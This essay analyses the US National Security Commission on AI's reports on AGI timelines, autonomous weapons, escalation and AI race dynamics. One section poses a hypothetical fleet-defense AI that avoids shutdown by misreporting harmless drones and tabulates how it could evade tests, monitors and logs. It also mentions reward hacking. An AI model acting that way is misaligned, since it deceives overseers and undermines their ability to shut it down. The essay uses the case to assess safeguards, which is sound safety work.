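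Some of this is hindsight, since many specialists were also cautious. AI100, a long-running Stanford study in which expert panels review the state of the field, reported in 2021 that machine-learning methods were "still far from producing fully general AI systems". But the panel also saw important progress towards generality in the last few years, and pointed to self-supervised learning, the method used to train GPT-3. Its judgment was more careful than the draft's because it acknowledged this progress and didn't say that general AI was decades away.

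### From the draft to the final report

The commissioners had received advice on this point. In September 2020, less than four months before the draft, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which all study risks from AI, answered the commission's request for public comments. In *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), they wrote that AGI might arrive "in coming years or decades" and that it deserved particular attention in the government's long-range forecasts because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty".

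GCRI, FLI and CHAI wanted intelligence and security officials to give more weight to emerging technologies when they wrote documents such as *Global Trends*, the National Intelligence Council's survey of the future. They did not ask the commissioners to believe that AGI was close. They warned against trusting any projection too much and advised the government to build institutions that could adjust when projections failed, citing the clause in the commission's mandate about an appropriate mechanism for managing AI as it evolved. Their comments also named a mismatch between an AI system's objectives and human goals as a possible cause of failure in power grids and nuclear command systems, and asked for more federal money for safety research.

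In the draft paragraph, the commissioners kept the word "decades" but dropped "years" and the mention of risk. They restored the risk in the final report, where they acknowledged the danger and called for research on value alignment.

Public comments on the draft may have prompted that addition, though the public had little time to submit them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) thanked the commissioners for a "brief opportunity to comment" but complained that the public had had too little say in their work. Without the addition on page 36, a reader would conclude that the commissioners saw no danger in AGI.

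Many readers probably never read the full AGI passage in NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*. The web page shows only the passage's heading and its first sentence, which repeats the draft word for word. The rest is behind a button labelled "More Details". Readers who don't click it will see the draft's sentence about the surprise of GPT-3, but not the term AGI.

### How often the terms appear

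Word counts give a rough idea of where the commissioners put their attention. The table covers the pages in which they introduced AI and explained why it mattered: pages 1 to 8 of the interim report, the introduction to the January draft (pages 3 to 12) and the prose of the draft's context chapter (pages 13 to 17). The counts include headings, plurals and possessives but exclude footnotes, contents lists and tables.

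| Term | Interim report, opening | Draft, introduction | Draft, context chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | about 25 | 0 |
| AGI or artificial general intelligence | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| General AI | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Superintelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment, align | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The draft mentions China and AGI mostly in different places. China appears about 25 times in the introduction, which doesn't mention AGI, but never in the prose of the chapter that discusses AGI. The commissioners wanted to win a race and wanted the country to pursue AGI, but in these pages they did not present AGI as something to race for.

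The zero counts call for more caution because they exclude chapter 4, on autonomous weapons, where accidents would most naturally come up. An author can also describe a loss of control without using the phrase. Counting "alignment" can overstate attention to AI risk, because officials use the word for any kind of agreement. NSCAI's October 2020 report, for example, included an annex on the "alignment" of its guidance with AI ethics principles, which referred to the match between the two lists, not to machines with unintended goals.

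### Two other official texts

The Obama White House had addressed the same subject in October 2016, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report also said that general AI was at least decades away, and attributed this view to a consensus of private-sector experts. It concluded that the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control should have little influence on current policy, and that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on existing safety, security and privacy problems. It recommended that the government monitor progress towards AI milestones at home and abroad.

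Whether or not their conclusion was right, the White House advisers stated the worry, gave a reason for setting it aside and proposed a way to find out if they were wrong. The commissioners had this example to work from, but in January 2021 they repeated only the forecast.

The British government went further in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, six months after the commission's final report. It said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously and promised to assess long-term risks to safety. Much like the commission's report, the strategy was mostly about growth, skills and investment, so a government could evidently promote AI and acknowledge the danger in the same document. Because of page 36, the final report is closer to the British position than to the January draft.

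### The forecast in late 2026

The forecast that AGI was "decades away" has held up poorly, though how poorly depends on the definition of AGI. By the draft's own definition, it failed within a few years, because public models now work across too many fields to be called narrow wedges of expertise.

The stricter definition of AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, is harder to test because a model can be much better than people at one kind of work and worse at another. Even so, after nearly six years of progress across so many fields, a confident forecast that such AI is decades away is hard to defend.

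By early 2025 the commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded in 2021, no longer assumed that AGI was a long way off. Its memo to the President, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), was about how to win an AGI competition with China. It recommended programmes modelled on efforts such as the Manhattan Project. The commissioners had written in 2019 that AI was "not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project".

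Part of the draft's forecast could still turn out to be right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, distinguishes the first demonstration of a capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society. People often treat these events as one, but they may come many years apart. The "enormous impact" that the commissioners expected could take decades even though the technical breakthroughs did not. The review gives no definitive date for AGI, on the grounds that such precision would be misleading. The commissioners could have said the same in January 2021, since they had called the timing "widely debated" fourteen months earlier.

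## How did it treat accidents, escalation and loss of human control?

The commissioners wrote far more about the dangers of existing AI than about those of AGI. One chapter of the final report covers weapons that might start or widen a war by mistake, and another covers systems that might fail in use. Eric Horvitz, the commissioner who led the work on ethics, also co-wrote a paper that discusses machines pursuing a badly chosen goal. Most of the dangers the commissioners described come from systems that work badly or from rivals who field them carelessly. Outside the short passage on AGI, they hardly considered highly capable systems pursuing a goal nobody intended.

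### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without a person choosing each one. In NSCAI's final report, Chapter 4 (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*) contains four judgments on such weapons and five recommendations.

The commissioners' first judgment was that armed forces can use these weapons lawfully if a human commander or operator authorises their use and engineers have designed and tested them properly. They cited a study which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents in which American forces caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Software that recognises targets more accurately could therefore save lives, but the study doesn't show that AI would be more accurate.

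The commissioners would let a weapon complete an attack alone once a person had authorised the strike on a target or group of targets, and that person would stay accountable for the result. A weapon that spends a long time over a city would need fresh authorisation more often than one under the sea or in space. The commissioners also wanted designers, where feasible, to build in points where a person must review the weapon's status before it continues. They feared that a stricter rule, such as requiring a person to approve every step, would push commanders towards cruder, unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

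Just Security, an online forum on national security law, said the commissioners should have examined more closely how unpredictable weapons could affect civilians. It pointed out that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target. This makes accountability harder, because the commander is responsible for a decision whose details the weapon determines later.

The second judgment was that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons. The main procedure is a 2012 directive under which senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces field it. But chapter 7, NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, says that the methods for testing older systems were "not sufficient" for AI and that agencies lacked common measures of trustworthiness. It calls for "an entirely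 new type" of testing. Chapter 4 does refer readers to chapter 7 for the details, but two rounds of official approval give much less assurance if the officials don't yet have good tests to rely on.

The commissioners had little confidence in other countries' procedures for autonomous weapons. They wrote that Russia had sent poorly performing robot vehicles into combat in Syria, and that a Chinese manufacturer advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. Neither country had published anything like the Pentagon's 2012 directive.

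Their last judgment was that the United States should not support a global ban. They gave three main reasons:

- Governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition.
- Inspectors would need access to a weapon's code at short notice, which no government was likely to allow.
- Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a treaty would mainly constrain democracies and might divide the United States from its allies.

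The argument about inspection is the best of these, since a software update could turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one overnight. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* presents the commission as refusing any binding prohibition, which slightly overstates its position. The commissioners wrote that a ban was "not currently" in the American interest, but left room for limits on particular kinds of weapon once inspectors could check them. They also asked the Defense and Energy departments to work on methods of checking. One idea was for weapons to produce tamper-proof records of their actions, which foreign inspectors could sample.

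### How a war could start by mistake

The commission expected AI to speed up fighting and leave less time to calm a crisis. It gave three ways unintended escalation could begin: a weapon might not perform as intended, weapons might interact on the battlefield in ways nobody had tested, or a machine or a person might misread a signal.

Interaction between rival systems is the hardest of these to prevent, because each side can test its own weapons thoroughly but rival armies don't test theirs together. The first full trial may take place during a crisis. GCRI, FLI and CHAI had warned the commissioners about this risk of "flash wars" and pointed to a RAND Corporation wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The three groups asked for more emergency lines of communication with rival governments, new protocols for calming a crisis quickly, and human oversight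 of any AI that controls highly destructive weapons.

The commissioners went a good way towards meeting those requests. They wanted the government to declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to include that declaration in the next Nuclear Posture Review (the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy), and to press Russia and China for the same commitment. The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* counted this among the commission's most dramatic recommendations, although American policy already required the President's explicit authorisation. Seeking the commitment from Russia and China was more ambitious, because Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorisation, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that Beijing would make such a pledge.

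The commissioners acknowledged that nobody could verify these pledges. They still thought pledges would help, because a government might automate its nuclear forces only out of fear that its rival was doing so. But they pointed out in an endnote that leaders who trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order would want automation whatever their rivals did.

The commissioners accepted an unverifiable pledge on nuclear weapons soon after rejecting an unverifiable ban on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible only because the pledge didn't require the United States to give up anything, while the ban would have denied it weapons it wanted. The difficulty of verification can't have been enough by itself to make them reject the ban.

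The pledge also covers only the final decision. In another endnote, the commissioners supported using AI for early warning and launch detection, partly to filter out false alarms. It might well do that, but a President who acted on a mistaken AI warning would not break the pledge, because a human would still have made the decision.

To reduce misunderstandings, the commissioners wanted American and Russian officials to discuss AI in their existing Strategic Security Dialogue. They also wanted an equivalent dialogue with China, which had resisted one for nearly a decade but seemed increasingly interested. American officials would use these meetings to explain the danger of fielding unsafe systems, urge rigorous testing and compare views on how a conventional conflict might escalate.

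The talks might eventually produce an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement that set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft meeting at sea. The three governments could also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems. In specified situations, these would stop the machines from escalating further until a person stepped in.

### The one mention of "loss of control"

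The phrase "loss of control" appears once in chapter 4, in a recommendation about the spread of weapons. The commissioners wanted research on features that would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming sophisticated autonomous weapons, and suggested sharing such methods with Russia and China to prevent the "proliferation or loss of control" of certain weapons. They were worried about unauthorised people gaining control of weapons, rather than about rightful owners being unable to stop them.

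An endnote to this recommendation comes closer to addressing that second problem. It describes how the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s for permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authority. The commissioners were not sure that AI had an equivalent. They wanted something that would reduce the risk of "unauthorized or accidental escalation by an AI system" without also greatly improving its military performance.

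A lock on a nuclear warhead doesn't make the explosion bigger, but a method that makes an AI weapon follow its orders more reliably will usually make it a better weapon too. A government therefore has reason to keep the method from its rivals, even if sharing it would make everyone safer. The commissioners didn't pursue this problem further, and proposed to consider cooperation case by case.

### Justified confidence

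Chapter 7 covers AI across the national security agencies, from intelligence analysis to weapons. The commissioners took the term "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, under which people need stronger grounds for confidence the more they depend on a system.

The commission described current AI as brittle, meaning it can work well in familiar conditions but fail when they change. Users can't easily tell in advance where its competence ends. The commission admitted in a footnote that there was less science to explain why, when and how AI systems fail than for other systems.

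The chapter's recommendations cover reliability, teamwork between people and machines, testing, leadership and accountability. The Pentagon would test systems continuously, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would supply and update the measures. Engineers would build systems that monitor their own components and contain errors. Each national security agency and military branch would appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI, which only the Defense Department had at the time. Staff would have a way to raise concerns about irresponsible development, and the most sensitive systems would go through a special review. The commissioners wanted the government to catch critical flaws "in time to prevent inadvertent disasters".

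The practical detail is in the Key Considerations, which the commission issued in July 2020 along with a shortened version, NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The commission put an updated abridgement in an appendix to the final report, and Horvitz and three co-authors published the extended text in April 2021. The advice came from a working group of four commissioners: Horvitz, Jason Matheny, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths.

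In the extended text, Horvitz and colleagues told agencies to record where a system's training data came from, what the system was for, how it connected to other systems, how they had tested it and when to test it again. Logs would let investigators reconstruct a failure. "Red teams" would attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy did. Before starting a project, agencies would ask about the risk of someone leaking, stealing or weaponising the technology. For a model list of questions, the text refers to *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 paper by former Navy secretary Richard Danzig on how militaries might lose control of the technologies they race to build.

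Horvitz and colleagues also warned that human oversight has limits. Designers sometimes rely on a person "in the loop" as the final safeguard, but people often defer to a computer and get into the habit of confirming its results without scrutiny. They may also freeze when a machine unexpectedly hands back control. This is a serious problem for chapter 4, where so much depends on a human commander's authorisation. Horvitz and colleagues recommended training operators, showing them how confident the system was in its results, and auditing the person and the machine as a pair. These measures should help, though probably least in a fast-moving attack, when the operator has only seconds to think.

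### Badly specified objectives

Many AI systems are built to maximise a score, which engineers call an objective function. The designers of a self-driving car, for example, might give points for both speed and safety, and the car's behaviour will depend on how much weight they give each. Horvitz and colleagues treated these weights as choices about values that someone in authority should make openly.

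They also listed ways for such a system to go wrong. In "reward hacking", a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. They compared the results of another failure, in which the objective leaves out something people care about, to the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. A footnote cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that is among the best-known early works on these problems.

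At least one commissioner put his name to a discussion of alignment, though "aligning" there mostly meant keeping AI consistent with American values and law. The proposed remedies were to document the objectives, have experts review them and set hard limits to rule out "disallowed outcomes". These are sensible if the designers have written the objective down.

A further problem, common in modern AI, is that a system trained to score well on a measure its developers chose may learn to pursue something else that happened to go with a high score. Suppose that engineers train a drone to return to its base, which always has the largest white roof in the area. The drone may learn to fly to large white roofs instead. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the written objective, and the engineers would discover the mistake only when the drone landed on the wrong building.

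### Research on safety

In chapter 7, the commissioners asked for more federal research on AI security, robustness, testing and interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its results). They also wanted a sustained programme on teamwork between people and machines. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases Final Report and Recommendations* highlighted the work on teamwork, including how much authority to delegate to a machine and how to keep its behaviour predictable.

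The summary of chapter 7 gives no budget for any of this. The blueprint for chapter 11, which sets the $32 billion target for non-defense AI research, names eleven priority areas that companies might neglect. Four of them are mainly about safety in a broad sense:

- testing, including better methods to "explore, predict, and control" what a system does;
- machine learning that can withstand attacks and difficult conditions;
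- the behaviour of many AI systems interacting with one another;
- ways to measure risk.

NSCAI did not reserve a share of the $32 billion for these four areas. An equal split among all eleven would have given them about $11.6 billion in 2026, but agencies could have met the overall target while spending almost nothing on them. NSCAI did estimate smaller sums elsewhere in the same blueprint, including $30 million for the facilities and equipment of the proposed National Technology Foundation and $125 million a year to support up to 100 leading researchers.

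The commission also estimated that 30 more National AI Research Institutes would cost $600 million, but it set none of that aside for safety. GCRI, FLI and CHAI had asked for safety and ethics to be central, well-funded parts of the programme.

The list of priorities also includes AI that can achieve goals with "minimal supervision", and more general AI. The topics under general AI include "self-awareness, assessment, and control", which seems to mean a machine's control of itself. As in the draft's paragraph on AGI, the commissioners didn't make either one conditional on progress in safety.

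### Why failures mattered

The commissioners worried mainly that technical failures in AI could weaken the country. AI systems are brittle, so some will fail. NSCAI argued in chapter 7 that if they fail often, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them, Congress won't fund them and the public won't support them. The country would then face AI-equipped opponents without enough AI of its own, which the January 2021 draft calls "an invitation to disaster".

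In the draft, NSCAI advised the country to "be quick, but don't hurry", a saying of the basketball coach John Wooden. Hurrying would be dangerous, it wrote, "if it caused Americans to lose confidence" in AI. But the commissioners were at least as worried about delay, which they warned "will push all of the risk onto the next generation of Americans". Breaking Defense (2019) reported that they had already agreed on the principle that adopting AI for defense was "an urgent national imperative". NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* concluded that the country "must act now to field AI systems".

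This way of thinking gives an official who wants AI quickly a selfish reason to pay for testing, because an embarrassing failure could set the effort back by years. Appeals to caution alone might have had less effect in the Pentagon.

The line about "all of the risk" is still wrong if taken literally. Delay increases the risk of facing a better-equipped enemy, but it reduces the risk of accidents, since an air-defense system still in the laboratory can't shoot down an airliner. In context, the commissioners were probably thinking only of the enemy, but the sentence leaves out the risks of adoption when they were weighing adoption against delay. Chapter 4 is more balanced because it treats an unintended war as a harm in itself, regardless of its effect on public confidence.

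The account also depends on people noticing failures. Trust falls after a visible crash, and engineers then have to fix the system. If a fault stays hidden, trust may keep rising and operators may give the system more to do. The commissioners knew that people can trust machines too much, but when they argued for adoption, the danger they described was that people would trust AI too little.

### A misread exercise

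To see what the commission's safeguards could do, suppose an automated system defends a group of American warships near a rival navy's annual exercise. One program tracks and classifies aircraft, another ranks the threats, and a third matches weapons to targets. Horvitz and colleagues used this kind of chain to illustrate how separate AI systems might feed into one another.

This year the rival flies a dense swarm of new drones low over the water. The swarm is unlike anything the first program has processed, and the program labels it an attack. The second puts the swarm at the top of its list, the third assigns missiles, and the ships' targeting radar switches on. The rival's automated defenses detect the radar and prepare to fire, which the American system classifies as further evidence of an attack. The crew has 40 seconds to decide whether to launch.

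Now suppose a far more capable system runs the fleet's defense and decides what the crew sees. During training, its developers counted every minute offline as a failure, and it learned to avoid being switched off. It recognises the exercise but predicts that the captain will shut it down for maintenance once the sea is quiet. It therefore keeps describing harmless drones as a possible threat, and the captain keeps postponing the shutdown.

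| Safeguard | System that misreads the exercise | Capable system that avoids shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in realistic conditions | Likely to help if the tests include unfamiliar drones | Weak if the system can recognise a test and behave well |
| Alert for unfamiliar conditions | Likely to help | No help, because the system understands the situation |
| Monitoring with a safe fallback mode | Catches erratic results | Weak, because the results look normal |
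| Human approval | May help, but the crew has little time and tends to defer | Prevents a launch but not the misleading reports |
| Tripwires and an incidents agreement | Could break the cycle between the two sides | Could limit the damage if the system can't alter the tripwire |
| Review of written objectives | Little help, because the objective is sound | Could find the penalty for time offline |
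| Logs and audits | Explain the mistake afterwards | Could reveal a pattern if the system can't edit the logs |

The first case is an accident, and the commission's safeguards suit it well. None is certain to work, but several could independently catch the mistake. A good stress test might include a swarm, an alert might warn the crew that the conditions were new to the software, and a tripwire might hold both navies back while officers talked by radio.

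The second case is a mild loss of control. The captain can still switch the system off but no longer gets accurate information about when to do so. Most of the safeguards are designed to detect poor performance, and this system performs very well. It might also behave well whenever it detected a test, like the call-centre software that cut customers off only when no supervisor was listening.

Some of the commission's ideas would still be useful. Careful reviewers might spot the penalty for time offline, though they would miss a goal that nobody had written down. Interpretability research might eventually show what the system was pursuing. Tripwires and limits on authority are probably the most valuable because they restrict what a system can do whatever its goals are, provided engineers prevent the system from tampering with them. The commissioners proposed these measures to stop machines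 from escalating a conflict, but the same measures would also help restrain a machine working against its owners.

In 2021 no armed force had a system like the one in the second case, so the commission reasonably gave most of the space to brittle software. But the commissioners were also advising the government to fund more autonomous and more general AI, and they could have asked which of their safeguards would still work if that research succeeded.

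### A base for later policy?

One can read all this as a sound start for AI safety policy. Proposals made years later use much the same tools. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for the military to certify AI before awarding a contract, with a standard document listing a system's known failure modes and appropriate uses. It treats brittleness and opacity as "upstream design problems", a view very close to that of the Key Considerations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* asks for systems that stay within their intended use and don't behave erratically in the field. These similarities suggest that the commission's advice on testing has lasted, though they don't prove that the commission influenced either document.

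Much of that advice would also apply to AGI, since people can't control a system without records, monitoring and a safe state to return it to.

The commissioners relied on more than good engineering to keep AI under control. Chapter 4 also draws on law, military command and diplomacy, and parts of chapter 7 cover audits, complaints and responsible officials. But throughout these chapters, the commissioners assumed that a system is under control if engineers have designed and tested it properly. This is nearly true of a missile-defense program that can only classify aircraft, but much less true of a system that can plan, because better planning makes an unintended goal harder to detect and correct.

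Horvitz and colleagues divided failures into intentional ones, which malicious people cause by attacking a system, and unintentional ones, such as reward hacking. They recommended creative and persistent attacks by red teams for the first kind, and tests under a thorough list of realistic conditions for the second. A capable system with an unintended goal doesn't fit this division, because nobody meant it to go wrong, but it might look for ways around its safeguards just as a hostile person would. Red teaming was the right method for such a system too, and they could have told agencies to use it on the assumption that the system itself might be the attacker.

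## Did its advice to win the race add to the danger it left out?

Testing a system as if it might be working against its owners takes time, and the commissioners told the country it had little. If being careful means going slower, their advice to win a race could make a badly controlled system more likely, even though none of them wanted one. In Vox in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper made this argument about the final report. Michael Klare objected to the race for a different reason in *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, published in The Nation.

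### Two critics

Piper praised the commissioners for grasping the scale of what AI might do but criticized their idea of what could go wrong. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, had written in *Letter from the Executive Director* that if America invested in AI "based on our values", it would help shape the world "for the good of all humankind". Piper answered that being built by a democracy does not make a misaligned system aligned.

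A democracy can decide, according to its values, who may use a system and for what purpose without controlling what the system has learned to pursue. Even a decent, law-abiding government could end up with software like the call-centre program that cut off difficult customers.

Piper also argued that racing encourages builders to cut corners. If she was right on both points, winning wouldn't remove the danger and trying to win would increase it. The final report's call for alignment research (page 36) partly addresses the first point but not the second, because safety research is of little use to builders who feel they have no time to apply it.

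Klare's objection doesn't depend on AI being misaligned. The commissioners' language reminded him of the Cold War, with China in place of the Soviet Union and AI in place of the bombers and missiles America once feared it lacked. In Klare's view, their refusal to support a ban on autonomous weapons left the United States racing to build them, for wars that would move faster and leave people a smaller role. He predicted an arms race "with little end in sight", which would take money from medicine and climate research, draw universities into military work and lead to discrimination against Chinese scholars. He also thought harnessing private companies to the armed forces would make the United States more like China.

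Klare overstates some of this. The commissioners' largest research target was for non-defense work, and Klare left out their proposals for a nuclear pledge and for talks with Russia and China. But those proposals were meant to manage a military competition the commissioners had already accepted, while Klare was asking whether to enter it. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, had already made a milder version of this criticism in response to the interim report, preferring a mix of competition and cooperation.

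### A model of cutting corners

Piper's second argument has a formal version that is older than the commission. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It works like this:

- Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between zero and some maximum.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
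- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

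The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own choice.

In one case, two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. Enmity is 1, so the follower gets nothing if the leader wins. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can overtake it with a level just under 0.5, which gives the follower almost a 50 percent chance of success. So the leader cuts its precautions and the follower cuts further, until the leader reaches a safety level of 0.3. The follower can't beat that even with no precautions, so the leader wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

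With enmity at 0.5, the teams stop cutting safety earlier. When the leader's safety level is 0.6, the follower could still win with a level just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3, because it gives the follower a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. The follower therefore has no reason to cut further, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

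| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

These percentages come from invented numbers and aren't forecasts, but the pattern is useful. Doubling the lead helps exactly as much as halving the enmity. But a country that widens its lead by treating its rival as an enemy could move from the second row to the fourth, where the lead is larger and the outcome is worse.

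More teams generally make the race more dangerous. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams that know each other's capabilities and 83 percent for five. The figures fall to 50 and 80 percent if no team knows any capabilities, including its own. Knowledge raises the risk because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a strong motive to skimp on safety.

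### How well does it fit 2021?

The model has one finish line and one winner, so it suits a race to AGI much better than the competition the commissioners described. They were mostly thinking about many separate uses of AI, and a country that comes second in face recognition can still use it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a later view, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. The more people believe that, the better the model describes their incentives.

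In the model, skimping on safety always makes a team faster. With the narrow AI of 2021, it could easily make a team slower, because a drone that keeps crashing has to go back for repairs. The commissioners relied on this when they argued that nobody would adopt unreliable systems. Their argument works for faults that people notice early, but a capable system that hides its fault would not be delayed for repairs.

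The most serious problem with the commission's advice is its assumption about who is racing. The commissioners treated countries as the competitors, but companies built the leading systems, and several of the strongest were American. In the model, a leader's safety depends on how far it is ahead of its nearest competitor. If Google is two months behind OpenAI, a two-year lead over a Chinese laboratory gives OpenAI no room for caution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

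Schmidt and Work's talk of a "values competition" suggests high enmity between the two governments. But an enmity of 1 would mean that a Chinese success was as bad as a catastrophe for everyone, and they didn't claim that. Also, no one in 2021 knew the size of the lead as precisely as the teams do in the worked example.

The teams in the model also can't make a deal. Armstrong and colleagues knew this was a simplification, and suggested that rivals could avoid a dangerous race by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. The commission's proposed dialogue with China might have built some trust, but its civilian agenda didn't include AI safety.

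### The case for winning

A defender of the commission can use the same model. Suppose the rival doesn't believe in the danger and works at a safety level of 0.1 whatever anyone else does. If the careful team stands aside, the chance of disaster is 90 percent. With a lead of 0.3, the careful team can win at a safety level just under 0.4, which reduces the chance to about 60 percent. With a lead of 0.9, it could win while taking almost every precaution. On these assumptions, staying well ahead is the safest policy, and slowing down would increase the danger.

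This is a good argument, but it holds only if the rival is careless as well as competitive. In the 70 percent case above, both teams fear disaster. If the leader refused to cut any corners, the follower would overtake it at a safety level just under 0.7. The leader would hate that result, but the chance of disaster would fall to about 30 percent.

The commissioners' doubts about China's procedures for autonomous weapons are little evidence of how a Chinese laboratory would handle AGI. NSCAI noted in a footnote that Chinese experts had taken an active part in several unofficial dialogues with Americans on the safety of military AI during the previous year. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the belief that China would press on if America slowed "one of the biggest misunderstandings" about AI in the two countries. At the other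 extreme, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control altogether, reasoning from AI's potential to amplify a state's power.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* treats unsafe AI and the loss of leadership to China as two catastrophes, and argues that the aims of avoiding them are "not inherently in tension". The model supports this when the lead is large, but a leader with a small lead has to choose between the two aims. The commissioners believed that the American lead was small and shrinking.

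A lead also helps safety only if someone uses the extra time for it. Neither Schmidt and Work's letter nor the executive summary specifies at what point the country should give up some of its lead to be more careful.

When Piper put her criticism to Gilman Louie, one of the commissioners, he told her that calling the competition an arms race was a mistake and that researchers should not skip steps. Parts of the commission's documents support this, including the draft's advice to be quick without hurrying and all of chapter 7. But NSCAI's executive summary referred to "the race for AI supremacy", and Schmidt and Work urged readers to "embrace the AI competition" partly because it would speed up innovation. The qualifications were easy to miss in a report of 700-odd pages, and FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* identified fielding AI quickly as its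 main message.

Louie's answer also leaves the problem to individual researchers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team wants to skip steps, but each does because it expects the other to. The commissioners understood this kind of trap and used the term "prisoner's dilemma" when they proposed their nuclear pledge. They could have considered something similar for developing very capable AI, where fear of a rival might lead each side to move too fast.

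### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer models suggest that competition doesn't always eliminate caution. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose each firm's profit grows by 4 percent a year when both race and 2 percent when both slow to the pace of safety research. If running ahead of that pace carries a constant risk of disaster above 2 percent a year, both firms are better off if both slow down.

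Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low and restraint is the only one when risk is high, but that either is possible in between. Two firms can therefore still get stuck in a race that neither wants. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because firms that can watch each other over time can respond to restraint by holding back too. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so their finding that knowledge is dangerous does not contradict this.

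*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler calculation with the same pattern. Two players who always act safely earn 59 points each. If only one always acts unsafely, that player earns 121.6 points, or nothing if disaster strikes. At a 50 percent risk, the unsafe choice is worth 60.8 points on average, so both players are tempted to make it and they end up with 34 each. Mutual safety becomes stable once the risk passes about 52 percent, but mutual unsafe play also remains stable until the risk passes 92 percent.

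In both studies, caution depends on how large the shared danger is, and in practice it will depend on how large people think it is. The commission's advice and its near-silence probably did the most harm together by making that danger seem small. The report gave officials many pages on the consequences of losing to China and very few on a disaster that would hurt both countries. A reader who took that balance as a guide would have assumed the low-risk case, where racing makes sense.

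Companies have since shown some restraint. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI called off a release in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. So competition doesn't force every company to release every model as soon as it can. But both companies are near the front of the race, and a company that was falling behind might find it much harder to hold back.

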